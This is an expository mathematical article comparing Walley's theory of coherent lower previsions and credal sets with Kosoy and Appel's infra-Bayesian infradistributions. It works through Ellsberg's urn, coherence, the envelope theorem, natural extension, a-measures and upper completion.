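# Infradistributions, coherent lower previsions and credal sets: what matches and what differs

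## Sets of probabilities and worst-case expectations

Imprecise probability is the study of uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures. Its models use a set of distributions, so an uncertain reward has a lower and an upper expected value instead of just one. The most developed theory in the field is that of coherent lower previsions, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. In 2020, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a theory called infra-Bayesianism. They call its basic object an infradistribution. An infra-Bayesian agent also holds a set where a Bayesian would hold one distribution, and it judges each option by the member of the set that is worst for that option. This similarity raises the question of how much of infra-Bayesianism restates Walley's theory.

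### Gambles and expectations

Both theories start from a set of outcomes, Ω, exactly one of which will happen. A gamble is a bounded real-valued function f on Ω, and f(ω) is the reward, possibly negative, that its holder gets if the outcome is ω. Each unit of reward must be worth the same to the holder however many units they already have. Money meets this condition only when the stakes are small compared with the holder's wealth. For this reason, Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* uses an example in which a game-show contestant is given 50,000 euros before he draws a ball for up to 10,000 more. The simplest gambles are bets on an event, whose reward is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

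A probability distribution p on a finite Ω gives every gamble an expectation,

E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. For a bet on an event this is just the event's probability. A Bayesian has one p and prefers whichever gamble has the higher expectation.

It is not always clear where p should come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might say 0.75 but would struggle to defend that figure against 0.7497. Miranda distinguishes two ways to understand this difficulty. Under incompleteness, the person has not been able to work out an exact probability, for lack of introspection or computing power. Under indeterminacy, there may be no exact opinion to work out, because the information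 is missing or conflicting. The philosopher Mark Kaplan holds that anyone with an exact probability for every hypothesis fails to give the evidence its due.

One can keep all the distributions that the evidence allows. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. The lower expectation of a gamble is its lowest expectation under any distribution in the set, and the upper expectation is its highest. If the set has only one member, both equal the ordinary Bayesian expectation.

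### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. The probability of red is 1/3, but the probability of black, q, could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the credal set consists of the distributions (1/3, q, 2/3 − q) for red, black and yellow.

Strictly speaking, q can take only 61 values, one for each possible number of black balls in the urn. Including the values between them doesn't change the worst-case expectations. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that any set of distributions gives the same worst-case expectations as its closed convex hull, so someone who cares only about worst cases may as well use closed convex sets from the start.

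Take a gamble that pays r on red, b on black and y on yellow. Its expectation is r/3 + qb + (2/3 − q)y. As q varies this traces a straight line, so the lowest value lies at one end of the range:

lower expectation = r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y)

upper expectation = r/3 + (2/3) × max(b, y)

Four bets are enough to show the pattern.

| Bet on | Pays on red | Pays on black | Pays on yellow | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
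|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The third row shows that lower expectations need not add up. Bets on black alone and on yellow alone each have a lower expectation of 0, but the two together have a lower expectation of 2/3, because black and yellow balls always make up 2/3 of the total. Someone who wrote down only the separate ranges, 0 to 2/3 for each color, would lose this link between them.

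The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the urn as a problem for the standard theory of rational choice. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and the same people prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, choosing the known odds both times. No single distribution makes both choices maximise expectation, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) nonetheless describes the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. The simple rule of comparing lower expectations reproduces both choices exactly, since the lower expectation is 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for black-or-yellow against 1/3 for red-or-yellow.

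Researchers disagree about how common the pattern is and what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a robust finding for many experimental subjects but also cites experiments in which it appeared less often than the literature suggests. One rival explanation, from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that people distrust anyone who offers them a bet and suspect that the odds can be manipulated. Comparing two formalisms doesn't require settling this dispute, because the comparison uses the urn only for its arithmetic.

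An agent can hold a set of distributions without ranking gambles by their worst case. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives an example that goes back to Teddy Seidenfeld and carries over easily to the urn. In the urn version, the choice is between a bet on black, a bet on yellow and a certain payment of 0.1. Both bets have a lower expectation of 0, so the worst-case rule (maximin) picks the payment. But whatever q is, one of the two bets has an expectation of at least 1/3, so no distribution in the credal set makes the payment the best choice. A rule proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi admits only options that are best under some distribution in the set, so it excludes the payment.

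Part of the oddity goes away if the person may toss a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. That mixed bet has an expectation of 1/3 for every q. Kosoy notes that under the worst-case rule, unlike the Bayesian one, a randomised decision can be strictly better than any fixed one. Maximin is one of several decision rules used in imprecise probability, whereas infra-Bayesian agents use it routinely.

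### Prices for buying and prices for selling

Walley's theory grew out of an argument about betting. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, especially in a 1937 paper, treated a person's degree of belief in a proposition as a fair price. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.7 will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays one euro if the proposition is true. An opponent may then choose any finite combination of purchases and sales at the person's stated prices. De Finetti showed that the opponent can guarantee the person a loss exactly when the prices break the rules of finitely additive probability.

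The statistician Cedric Smith, in 1961, and Peter Williams, in 1975, dropped the requirement that the buying and selling prices be the same. In Wheeler's illustration, a person will pay up to 30 cents for the one-euro contract and will sell it for 70 cents or more, but need not trade at prices in between. The lower expectation of a bet is then the highest price the person will pay for it. For a bet on red in Ellsberg's urn, the highest buying price and the lowest selling price are both 1/3. For a bet on black they are 0 and 2/3, and the gap measures how little the person knows about the 60 balls.

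Williams set out his theory in a technical report that was not published in a journal until 2007. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed the idea at length. In Walley's terms, a lower prevision assigns to each gamble the highest price a person is willing to pay for it, and it is coherent if no combination of other acceptable bets would justify a higher price. Walley names de Finetti, Smith and Williams among the main influences in the preface.

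De Finetti would probably not have praised Walley's theory in return. In *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) reviewed his few remarks on imprecise probabilities and found them mostly critical. In a 1962 paper, he and Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg had just attacked, compared an imprecise probability to the area of a triangle when only its longest and shortest sides are known. We can only bound the area, but that doesn't mean the triangle has an indeterminate area. De Finetti thought that bounds on a probability likewise don't show that the probability is indeterminate. He took an interval as a sign that someone's opinion had not yet been fully elicited. This is incompleteness in Miranda's sense, and Walley's theory allows for both incompleteness and indeterminacy.

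### Hypotheses for an agent smaller than its world

Kosoy came to sets of distributions through machine learning. A Bayesian learner has a collection of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The strongest guarantees for such a learner assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is called realizability. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) objected that this assumption is often unrealistic because a forecaster always needs more computation than any hypothesis it uses, so the environment would have to be simpler than the forecaster.

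A very complicated environment may still have some simple features. Kosoy's example is a stream of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits can be anything. The learner may be unable to write down a correct distribution for the whole stream, but the set of all distributions with the repeating property is easy to describe. Kosoy called such a convex set an incomplete model. It combines ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which one has no basis for assigning probabilities. The main theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies.

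Unlike a forecaster, which only observes, the agents in the 2020 posts also act. Appel wrote the posts under the forum name Diffractor and credited Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel argued that realizability is impossible for an artificial general intelligence because its environment is the entire world, which contains the agent itself and perhaps other, even more complex agents. Appel concluded that a hypothesis should be a closed convex set of probability distributions, and that the agent should choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. "Murphy" is the posts' nickname for whatever picks the worst case. Kosoy and Appel could find no satisfactory way to update such a set on an observation, so they replaced its probability distributions with a-measures, each of which pairs a measure with a constant.

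Worst-case reasoning protects against a bad prior, but it can perform much worse than reasoning from a good one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple infra-Bayesian agent with several Bayesian ones on a choice between two slot-machine arms. In risky worlds, the arm that paid out more often also sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret (the shortfall from what the best fully informed policy would earn) was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior, while a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure of safety had a median regret of 609.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for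 a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

Appel and Kosoy developed the basics of infra-Bayesianism independently of Walley's work. The introductory post says that the approach "builds on" imprecise probability, but in the next post Appel wrote that they had come across that literature only afterwards. The vocabularies have since converged, and Kosoy's 2024 thesis uses the terms "credal set" and "lower prevision", as Walley's followers do. Aryal and colleagues cite both Walley and Levi as predecessors but maintain that infra-Bayesianism is "not merely a direct application of credal sets", citing the constant in the a-measure as the reason.

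## Coherent lower previsions and credal sets

To judge whether infra-Bayesianism goes beyond credal sets, we need to state Walley's theory exactly. The theory can describe a person's uncertainty by the prices they would pay for gambles, the set of gambles they would accept, or a credal set, and these three descriptions are interchangeable. We start with prices because the theory's consistency rules are about buying and selling.

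### Buying and selling prices

A person's lower prevision of a gamble f, written L(f), is the supremum of the prices they would pay for f. The person accepts the transaction f − L(f) + ε for every ε > 0, which means they would buy f at any price below L(f). Miranda points out that this doesn't settle whether they would also pay exactly L(f).

The upper prevision U(f) is the infimum of the prices at which the person will sell f. Selling f for a price s leaves the seller with s − f. Buying the gamble −f for the price −s leaves the buyer with the same thing. A person should therefore treat the two deals alike, which gives the conjugacy relation

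U(f) = −L(−f).

In Ellsberg's urn, the negative of a bet on black pays −1 on black and 0 otherwise. Its lowest expectation is −2/3, so the selling price of the bet on black is 2/3, as before. Since conjugacy turns any statement about selling prices into one about buying prices, the theory can be stated using L alone.

L can be defined on any collection K of gambles, even one with only three or four. Walley's consistency conditions apply to any such K, and they rest on three assumptions that Miranda lists: a person does not accept a transaction that loses in every outcome; someone who accepts a transaction also accepts any other that pays at least as much in every outcome; and sums and positive multiples of acceptable transactions are also acceptable.

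The assumption about adding and multiplying depends on every unit of reward being worth the same to the person. For money, this is true only when the stakes are small. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, repeat Walley's suggestion that gambles should use lottery tickets as the reward. If all the tickets are for one prize, each extra ticket adds the same amount to the holder's chance of winning, however many they already have.

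### Sure loss and incoherence

Suppose someone will pay up to 0.4 for a bet on red, 0.4 for a bet on black and 0.3 for a bet on yellow. Buying all three costs 1.1, and exactly one pays 1, so the buyer loses 0.1 whichever ball comes out. The buyer need not pay the full L(f), but lowering each price by 0.01 still leaves a certain loss of 0.07.

A lower prevision avoids sure loss if no package of purchases has this defect. For every finite list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ in K, with repetitions allowed,

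sup Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the supremum runs over the outcomes ω.

Prices can pass this test and still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose someone will pay up to 1/3 for a bet on red, 0.1 for a bet on black and 0.4 for a bet on red-or-black. No package of these bets loses for certain, because in an urn with 30 balls of each colour none of them would cost more than its expected payout. But the bets on red and on black together pay exactly what the bet on red-or-black pays, and the person will spend up to 13/30, about 0.433, on the pair. Their maximum of 0.4 for red-or-black is therefore too low given their other two prices.

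Coherence rules this out. L is coherent if, for all non-negative integers n and m and all gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ in K,

sup { Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − m[f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

In the example, let f₁ and f₂ be the bets on red and black, let f₀ be the bet on red-or-black, and set m = 1. The payoffs cancel, leaving −1/3 − 0.1 + 0.4 = −1/30 in every outcome, so the condition fails. Setting m = 0 gives the condition for avoiding sure loss, which is therefore weaker.

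Incoherence is harder to spot when it links a buying price for one gamble to a selling price for another. Miranda's game-show contestant will pay up to 5,000 euros for a prize worth 10,000 if he draws a green ball, 5,000 if red and nothing if black. He will not sell a second prize, worth nothing on green, 5,000 on red and 9,000 on black, for less than 6,000. Buying the first prize for 5,000 changes his wealth by 5,000, 0 or −5,000 on green, red and black. Selling the second for 5,000 would change it by 5,000, 0 or −4,000. The sale is at least as good as the purchase whichever ball he draws, so if he accepts the purchase, he has no reason to insist on more than 5,000 for the sale.

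A lower prevision can be coherent even if it expresses complete ignorance. De Cooman and Miranda model complete ignorance with the vacuous lower prevision, which sets L(f) = inf f for every gamble f. A person who holds it never pays more for a gamble than the amount it is certain to return. Walley granted that coherence may be too weak to capture all the requirements of rationality. Miranda therefore treats coherence as a necessary condition, to which one can add judgements of symmetry or independence.

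### Three axioms

If K is a linear space, meaning that sums and multiples of gambles in K are also in K, coherence takes a much simpler form. The set of all gambles is such a space. L is then coherent exactly when, for all gambles f and g in K and every λ > 0,

1. L(f) ≥ inf f (accepting sure gains)
2. L(λf) = λL(f) (positive homogeneity)
3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g) (superadditivity)

A Bayesian expectation satisfies the third axiom with equality. The axiom also allows strict inequality, as in the urn, where a bet on black and a bet on yellow are worth 0 each but 2/3 together.

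Several other properties follow in a line or two. Homogeneity gives L(0) = L(2 × 0) = 2L(0), so L(0) = 0. For monotonicity, suppose f ≥ g in every outcome and write f as g + (f − g). Then

L(f) ≥ L(g) + L(f − g) ≥ L(g) + inf(f − g) ≥ L(g).

A constant gamble c must have the price c. The first axiom gives L(c) ≥ c and L(−c) ≥ −c, while superadditivity gives L(c) + L(−c) ≤ L(0) = 0. Hence L(c) ≤ −L(−c) ≤ c, and so L(c) = c. Superadditivity now gives L(f + c) ≥ L(f) + c. Applying the same inequality to f + c and the constant −c gives L(f) ≥ L(f + c) − c. Together these yield constant additivity:

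L(f + c) = L(f) + c.

Monotonicity and constant additivity imply that if two gambles never differ by more than δ, their lower previsions differ by at most δ. Small errors in the payoffs therefore cause only small errors in the price.

The first axiom also fixes the scale by forcing L(1) = 1. In *n-Monotone exact functionals*, De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008) study a class of functionals, defined by Sebastian Maaß, that don't have to meet this condition. They are monotone, homogeneous and superadditive and satisfy Γ(f + c) = Γ(f) + Γ(c) for constant c, but may give the constant 1 any non-negative value. Each is a coherent lower prevision multiplied by a non-negative number, so dropping the normalisation adds only a scale factor. With the sign reversed, these functionals are the coherent risk measures of mathematical finance.

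The urn's prices satisfy the axioms because their formula, r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y), is a weighted average of two coherent lower previsions. The first, r, is the expectation of someone certain that the ball is red. The second, min(b, y), belongs to someone who knows only that the ball is black or yellow, and takes the smaller of those two payoffs. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, call the second the vacuous lower prevision relative to an event. A weighted average of two coherent lower previsions is also coherent, by a theorem of Walley's that *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) restates.

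### The cone of almost-desirable gambles

One can list the gambles a person would take for free instead of listing prices. Let D be the set of all gambles f with L(f) ≥ 0. If f is in D, the person accepts f plus any positive amount, and Walley calls f almost-desirable.

By the axioms, sums and positive multiples of gambles in D are also in D, so D is a convex cone. It contains every non-negative gamble and no gamble whose payoffs all lie below some negative number. It is also closed, meaning that if f + δ is in D for every δ > 0, then f is in D.

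The lower prevision is easy to get back from the cone:

L(f) = max { c : f − c is in D }.

By definition, f − c is in D when L(f − c) ≥ 0. By constant additivity, this means L(f) − c ≥ 0, so the largest such c is L(f). De Cooman and Miranda also show that, conversely, any cone with the properties just listed yields a coherent lower prevision through this formula, and that the two operations are inverses of each other.

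For the urn, a gamble paying r, b and y on red, black and yellow is in D when r + 2b ≥ 0 and r + 2y ≥ 0. Subtracting c from a bet on red leaves payoffs of 1 − c, −c and −c. Both inequalities become 1 − 3c ≥ 0, so c can be at most 1/3. Subtracting c from a bet on black leaves −c, 1 − c and −c. The second inequality becomes −3c ≥ 0, so c can be at most 0.

The cone for the urn is a wedge between two planes. The line where they meet consists of the multiples of the gamble that pays 2 on red and −1 otherwise. That gamble and its negative are both in D, because the person is willing to bet either on or against red at these odds. No gamble outside this line is in D together with its negative.

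D contains its boundary, where L(f) = 0, although the prices do not determine whether the person would accept those gambles as they stand. Two people with identical lower previsions could differ on whether to accept them. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considered this a shortcoming of lower previsions, because they cannot distinguish strictly preferring one gamble to another from finding it at least as good. He suggested sets of desirable gambles as a more general foundation. Walley used one notion of desirability in 1991 and another in 2000, and the standard modern monograph, Troffaes and de Cooman's *Lower Previsions* (2014), originally swapped them. Matthias Troffaes corrected this in the errata.

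The cone also defines a preference between gambles. A person finds f at least as good as g if f − g is in D, which means they would swap g for f if they also received any positive payment, however small. In Ellsberg's first choice, swapping a bet on black for a bet on red gives 1 on red, −1 on black and 0 on yellow, with a lower prevision of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The reverse swap also has a lower prevision of −1/3. So by this definition the person finds neither bet at least as good as the other, whereas under the worst-case rule they prefer red.

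If L(f − g) ≥ 0, superadditivity gives L(f) ≥ L(g), so the two criteria never contradict each other. But maximin ranks every pair, including those where L(f − g) and L(g − f) are both negative. Ellsberg's pattern of choices therefore follows from maximin but not from coherence alone.

Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. De Cooman and Miranda illustrate this with two gambles on a coin. One wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and the other does the opposite. Someone who knows the coin is fair is indifferent, and would swap either gamble for the other if offered any payment, however small. Someone who knows nothing about the coin would not, since a swap in either direction might cost two euros. A Bayesian whose beliefs treat heads and tails alike must assign 1/2 to each in both situations, and so cannot represent the difference between them.

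### Credal sets and the envelope theorem

If a person's buying and selling prices agree for every gamble, then L(−f) = −L(f), and applying superadditivity to f and g and then to −f and −g gives L(f + g) = L(f) + L(g). L is then a linear prevision, or ordinary expectation. De Finetti required everyone's prices to agree in this way. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, called that requirement the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and found none of the arguments for it compelling.

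Walley's gambles include every bounded function on Ω. A linear prevision therefore assigns a probability to every subset of Ω, and the axioms guarantee that these probabilities are finitely additive but not that they are countably additive. Walley's 1991 theory does not cover unbounded rewards. The second half of *Lower Previsions* does, and Troffaes (2014) recalls in *Two New Books on Imprecise Probability Theories* that the book began as an attempt to include them.

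Given a lower prevision L on K, let M(L) be the set of all linear previsions E with E(f) ≥ L(f) for every f in K. These are the expectations under which none of the person's buying prices is too high. The envelope theorem connects this set to the two consistency conditions:

- L avoids sure loss exactly when M(L) is not empty.
- L is coherent exactly when L(f) = min { E(f) : E in M(L) } for every f in K.

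The earlier examples fail in these ways. No distribution gives red, black and yellow probabilities of at least 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Many distributions give red at least 1/3 and black at least 0.1, but all of them give red-or-black at least 13/30, so the minimum is above the stated price of 0.4.

The theorem also gives a one-to-one correspondence between coherent lower previsions on the set of all gambles and non-empty, convex, weak*-closed sets of linear previsions. Weak*-closed means closed under pointwise limits. If members of the set approach some E, meaning that their values on each gamble f approach E(f), then E is also in the set. When Ω is finite, this is ordinary closedness for lists of probabilities, and these sets are the credal sets of the previous section.

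The proof separates a point from a convex set. Let L be a coherent lower prevision on all gambles, f a gamble and ε > 0. The gamble f − L(f) − ε has lower prevision −ε, so it lies outside the cone D. Because D is closed and convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a linear functional that is non-negative on D and negative at f − L(f) − ε. This functional is non-negative on all non-negative gambles. Its value at the constant gamble 1 must be positive, or it would be zero everywhere, so dividing the functional by that value gives a linear prevision, E.

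For any gamble g, the difference g − L(g) is in D, so E(g) ≥ L(g) and E belongs to M(L). We also have E(f) < L(f) + ε. Since ε was arbitrary, L(f) is the infimum of E(f) over M(L), and some member attains it because M(L) is compact.

Finally, we show that a closed convex set M is the only one with its lower envelope. Let L be that envelope, and let E₀ be a linear prevision outside M. A second separation argument, this time in the space of linear previsions, gives a gamble f for which E₀(f) is less than E(f) for every E in M, and hence less than L(f). E₀ is therefore not in M(L), so M(L) has no members outside M. In the urn example, the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) lies outside the credal set. A bet on black-or-yellow separates it from the set, because the bet's expectation is 0.6 under this distribution but its lower prevision is 2/3.

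A credal set can be interpreted in two ways. In what Miranda and others call the Bayesian sensitivity analysis interpretation, one member is the correct distribution, but the person does not know which. In Walley's behavioural interpretation, the set is only another way of writing down the person's prices, and none of its members need be correct. De Cooman and Miranda stress that the envelope theorem permits the first interpretation without requiring it. It also hardly matters whether the definition starts from lower envelopes or from the axioms. Walley's 1999 paper defines a coherent lower prevision as a lower envelope and gives the three axioms afterwards.

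### Natural extension

Prices for a few gambles have consequences for others. Suppose a person has priced the gambles in K, and that for some other gamble f and some number c there are gambles gᵢ in K and numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

f(ω) − c ≥ Σ λᵢ[gᵢ(ω) − L(gᵢ)] for every outcome ω.

The right-hand side is a package of purchases at prices the person has already set. Buying f for c is at least as good in every outcome, so the person should be willing to pay any price below c for f. The natural extension N(f) is the highest value of c that one can reach in this way:

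N(f) = sup inf { f(ω) − Σ λᵢ[gᵢ(ω) − L(gᵢ)] },

where the infimum is over outcomes and the supremum is over all finite choices of gᵢ and λᵢ.

Suppose a person has settled only that 1/3 is a fair price for a bet on red, for both buying and selling. How much should the person pay for a gamble f worth 6 on red, 3 on black and 9 on yellow? Subtracting the net gain from three bets on red, bought at 1/3 each, leaves 4 on red, 4 on black and 10 on yellow. The smallest of these is 4, so N(f) is at least 4. No other package of bets gives a higher minimum, because the distribution (1/3, 2/3, 0) agrees with the fair price for red and gives f an expectation of 4.

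The same method works for any payoffs r, b and y. Let c be the smaller of b and y. A guaranteed payment of c, together with r − c bets on red, never pays more than the gamble. (If r is below c, the person sells bets on red.) This combination is worth c + (r − c)/3, which equals r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y). That is the formula for the urn's lower expectation, so a single fair price for red is enough to generate the whole model.

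The fair price of 1/3 is both a buying price and a selling price, and both affect the natural extension. For example, a gamble that pays 0 on red, 3 on black and 9 on yellow has a natural extension of 2. If the person had named 1/3 only as a buying price, the natural extension would be 0, because that price alone doesn't rule out an urn full of red balls.

The envelope theorem gives a second way to compute the natural extension:

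N(f) = min { E(f) : E in M(L) }.

With finitely many outcomes and finitely many prices, finding the best package of bets and finding the worst distribution are dual linear programmes. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) uses linear programming to find lower expectations for random processes with imprecise transition probabilities.

N is the smallest coherent lower prevision on all gambles that is nowhere below L on K. Any other would commit the person to paying more for some gamble than the original prices justify. If L is coherent, N agrees with it on K. If L avoids sure loss but is not coherent, N corrects it. The price of 0.4 for red-or-black rises to 13/30, and the contestant's selling price for the second prize falls from 6,000 euros to 5,000. N cannot correct prices that incur a sure loss. The losing package enters the formula with a minus sign and counts as a certain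 gain, and because λ can be arbitrarily large, N(f) is infinite for every gamble f.

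## Infradistributions, a-measures and upper completion

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, the pairs that Kosoy and Appel use in place of probability distributions. They published one definition in August 2020 and a revised one in December that allows a different set of rewards.

### A measure and a constant

On a finite set of outcomes, a measure m gives each outcome ω a non-negative mass m(ω). The masses need not add up to 1. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (m, b) in which m is a measure and b is a number no smaller than 0. It gives a function f the value

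m(f) + b, where m(f) = Σ m(ω) f(ω).

If m has total mass λ, we can write it as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution. The value is then λ times the expectation of f under μ, plus a constant b that the holder receives whatever happens. An ordinary probability distribution is the case λ = 1 and b = 0. Aryal and colleagues explain that b represents the value of branches that an observation has ruled out.

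For Ellsberg's urn, let μ_Y = (1/3, 0, 2/3) be the distribution over red, black and yellow if all 60 unknown balls are yellow. The a-measure (½μ_Y, ½) gives a bet that pays 1 on red the value ½ × 1/3 + ½ = 2/3. This is the expected payoff if a fair coin decides whether the bet goes ahead with the all-yellow urn or the organiser cancels it and pays 1 instead.

A set H of a-measures gives each function f the worst-case value

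h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

Suppose H contains only (μ_B, 0) and (½μ_Y, ½). A bet on black is worth 2/3 under the first a-measure and ½ under the second, so its worst-case value is ½. Doubling the stake raises the first value to 4/3 but leaves the second at ½, because μ_Y gives black no probability. The worst-case value therefore stays at ½. Under a coherent lower prevision it would double, because coherent lower previsions are positively homogeneous.

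Kosoy and Appel also require h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the constant functions. Every a-measure gives the function 0 the value b and the function 1 the value λ + b, so the lowest b in the set must be 0 and the lowest λ + b must be 1. The example meets both conditions.

A set that fails these conditions can usually be repaired by subtracting h(0) from every constant and then dividing everything by h(1) − h(0). For example, take all the a-measures (½μ, ¼) with μ in the urn's credal set. Here h(0) = ¼ and h(1) = ¾, so subtracting ¼ and dividing by ½ turns each (½μ, ¼) into (μ, 0), which gives back the credal set. Appel likens this to rescaling a utility function so that it runs from 0 to 1.

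The repair fails if h(0) = h(1). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every gamble then has the same worst-case value, so it makes no difference which one the agent picks. The Bayesian counterpart is conditioning on an event of probability 0.

### Additions that change no value

Many sets of a-measures define the same assignment of worst-case values to functions. To represent each assignment by a single set, Kosoy and Appel enlarge each set as far as they can without changing any of these values.

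As with sets of distributions, taking the closed convex hull of H does not change any worst-case value, because m(f) + b is linear and continuous in (m, b). So we can assume that H is closed and convex.

Next, adding another pair to an element of H gives a new element whose value at f is the sum of the two values. If the added pair's value is never negative, the new element's value is never lower than the old one's, so including it in H changes nothing. Which pairs meet this condition depends on which functions we allow.

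| Functions allowed | Pairs (m, b) whose value is never negative |
|---|---|
| Values from 0 to 1 | m may have negative masses, if b is at least their total size |
| Any bounded non-negative values | m has no negative masses and b ≥ 0 |
| Any bounded values | m = 0 and b ≥ 0 |

The August definition uses the first row and the December definition uses the last. The middle row is a possible compromise that would add exactly the a-measures.

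### August 2020: rewards from 0 to 1

If no reward can exceed 1, one can take mass away from an outcome and make up for it with the constant. Remove mass t from the outcome ω and add t to b. The value of f changes by

t − t f(ω) = t(1 − f(ω)),

which is never negative because f(ω) is at most 1.

For instance, moving a mass of 1/6 from black to the constant in (μ_B, 0) gives the a-measure ((1/3, 1/2, 0), 1/6). A bet on black still has value 2/3, but a bet on red has value 1/2 instead of 1/3. The change does not lower the value of any function bounded between 0 and 1.

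The pair added here has a mass of −t at ω and a constant of t. Because its mass is negative, it isn't an a-measure. Kosoy and Appel call it an sa-measure, where the s stands for "signed". An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may have negative masses and b is at least as large as their total size. This condition keeps the pair's value from being negative for any function with values in [0, 1]. The function that gives the lowest value equals 1 wherever m is negative and 0 elsewhere, and that value is b minus the total size of the negative masses.

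The upper completion of a set consists of every sum of an element of the set and an sa-measure. Appel and Kosoy proved that if the set is non-empty, closed and convex, nothing else can be added without changing the set's worst-case expectations. Suppose that a pair M lies outside the upper completion. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives a linear functional φ that is lower at M than at every element of the upper completion. φ cannot be negative on any sa-measure, because adding a large enough multiple of that sa-measure to an element of the set would then bring φ below its value at M.

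We can now read a function off φ. Write δ_ω for a unit mass at ω, and let

f(ω) = φ(δ_ω, 0) / φ(0, 1).

The denominator is positive, since φ would otherwise be zero everywhere. Both (δ_ω, 0) and (−δ_ω, 1) are sa-measures, so φ is non-negative on both, and f(ω) therefore lies between 0 and 1. On any pair, φ is a positive constant times the value that the pair gives f. M therefore gives f a lower value than every element of the set does, so adding M would change h(f).

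A minimal point is an element of the set that we cannot write as another element plus a non-zero sa-measure. Every element is a minimal point or lies above one, so the minimal points alone determine h. Conversely, two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to at least one function. The upper completion is the largest set that represents the same infradistribution.

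Whether an a-measure is minimal depends on the rest of the set. For example, (½μ_Y, ½) equals (μ_Y, 0) plus the sa-measure (−½μ_Y, ½), so it is redundant in any set that contains (μ_Y, 0). It is minimal in the earlier set with (μ_B, 0), because moving from (μ_B, 0) to (½μ_Y, ½) removes a mass of 1/6 from red and 2/3 from black, a total of 5/6, but adds a constant of only ½.

Although the completed set contains points with negative mass, the August definition requires all the set's minimal points to be a-measures. Moving mass from black to the constant shows why the construction doesn't use only a-measures from the start. Both (μ_B, 0) and ((1/3, 1/2, 0), 1/6) are a-measures, but adding an a-measure to the first cannot produce the second, because it cannot reduce the mass on black.

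To represent this infinite set in a program, Aryal and colleagues store only the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points, much as one stores a polygon by its corners. For Ellsberg's urn, these are the two a-measures (μ_B, 0) and (μ_Y, 0).

### December 2020: all bounded rewards

The December definition allows every bounded continuous function, including those with negative values or values above 1. Moving mass to the constant can now lower a function's value. If a gamble pays 10 on black, moving a mass of 1/6 from black to the constant removes 10/6 from its value and adds only 1/6.

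If m(f) + b is non-negative for every bounded f, then m must be zero. Otherwise, we could take some f with m(f) non-zero and multiply it by a large positive or negative number to make the total negative. Upper completion therefore now adds only one kind of pair, namely every pair with the same measure as an existing element and a larger constant. A minimal point is an element with the lowest constant among elements that have the same measure.

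The new definition distinguishes sets that were equal under the old one. For example, the set containing only (μ_Y, 0) and the set that also contains (½μ_Y, ½) give the same result for every function with values between 0 and 1, because ½E(f) + ½ is never less than E(f) when E(f) is at most 1. But a gamble that pays 3 on yellow has a value of 2 under the first set and 1 + ½ = 1.5 under the second.

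Appel counted this extra information as a disadvantage, since it is useless if the agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1. The normalisation also becomes less natural. The constants 0 and 1 are the worst and best functions with values between 0 and 1, but they have no special role among all bounded functions, so one could just as well require h(−1) = −1. Kosoy and Appel kept the original normalisation because they had no better one.

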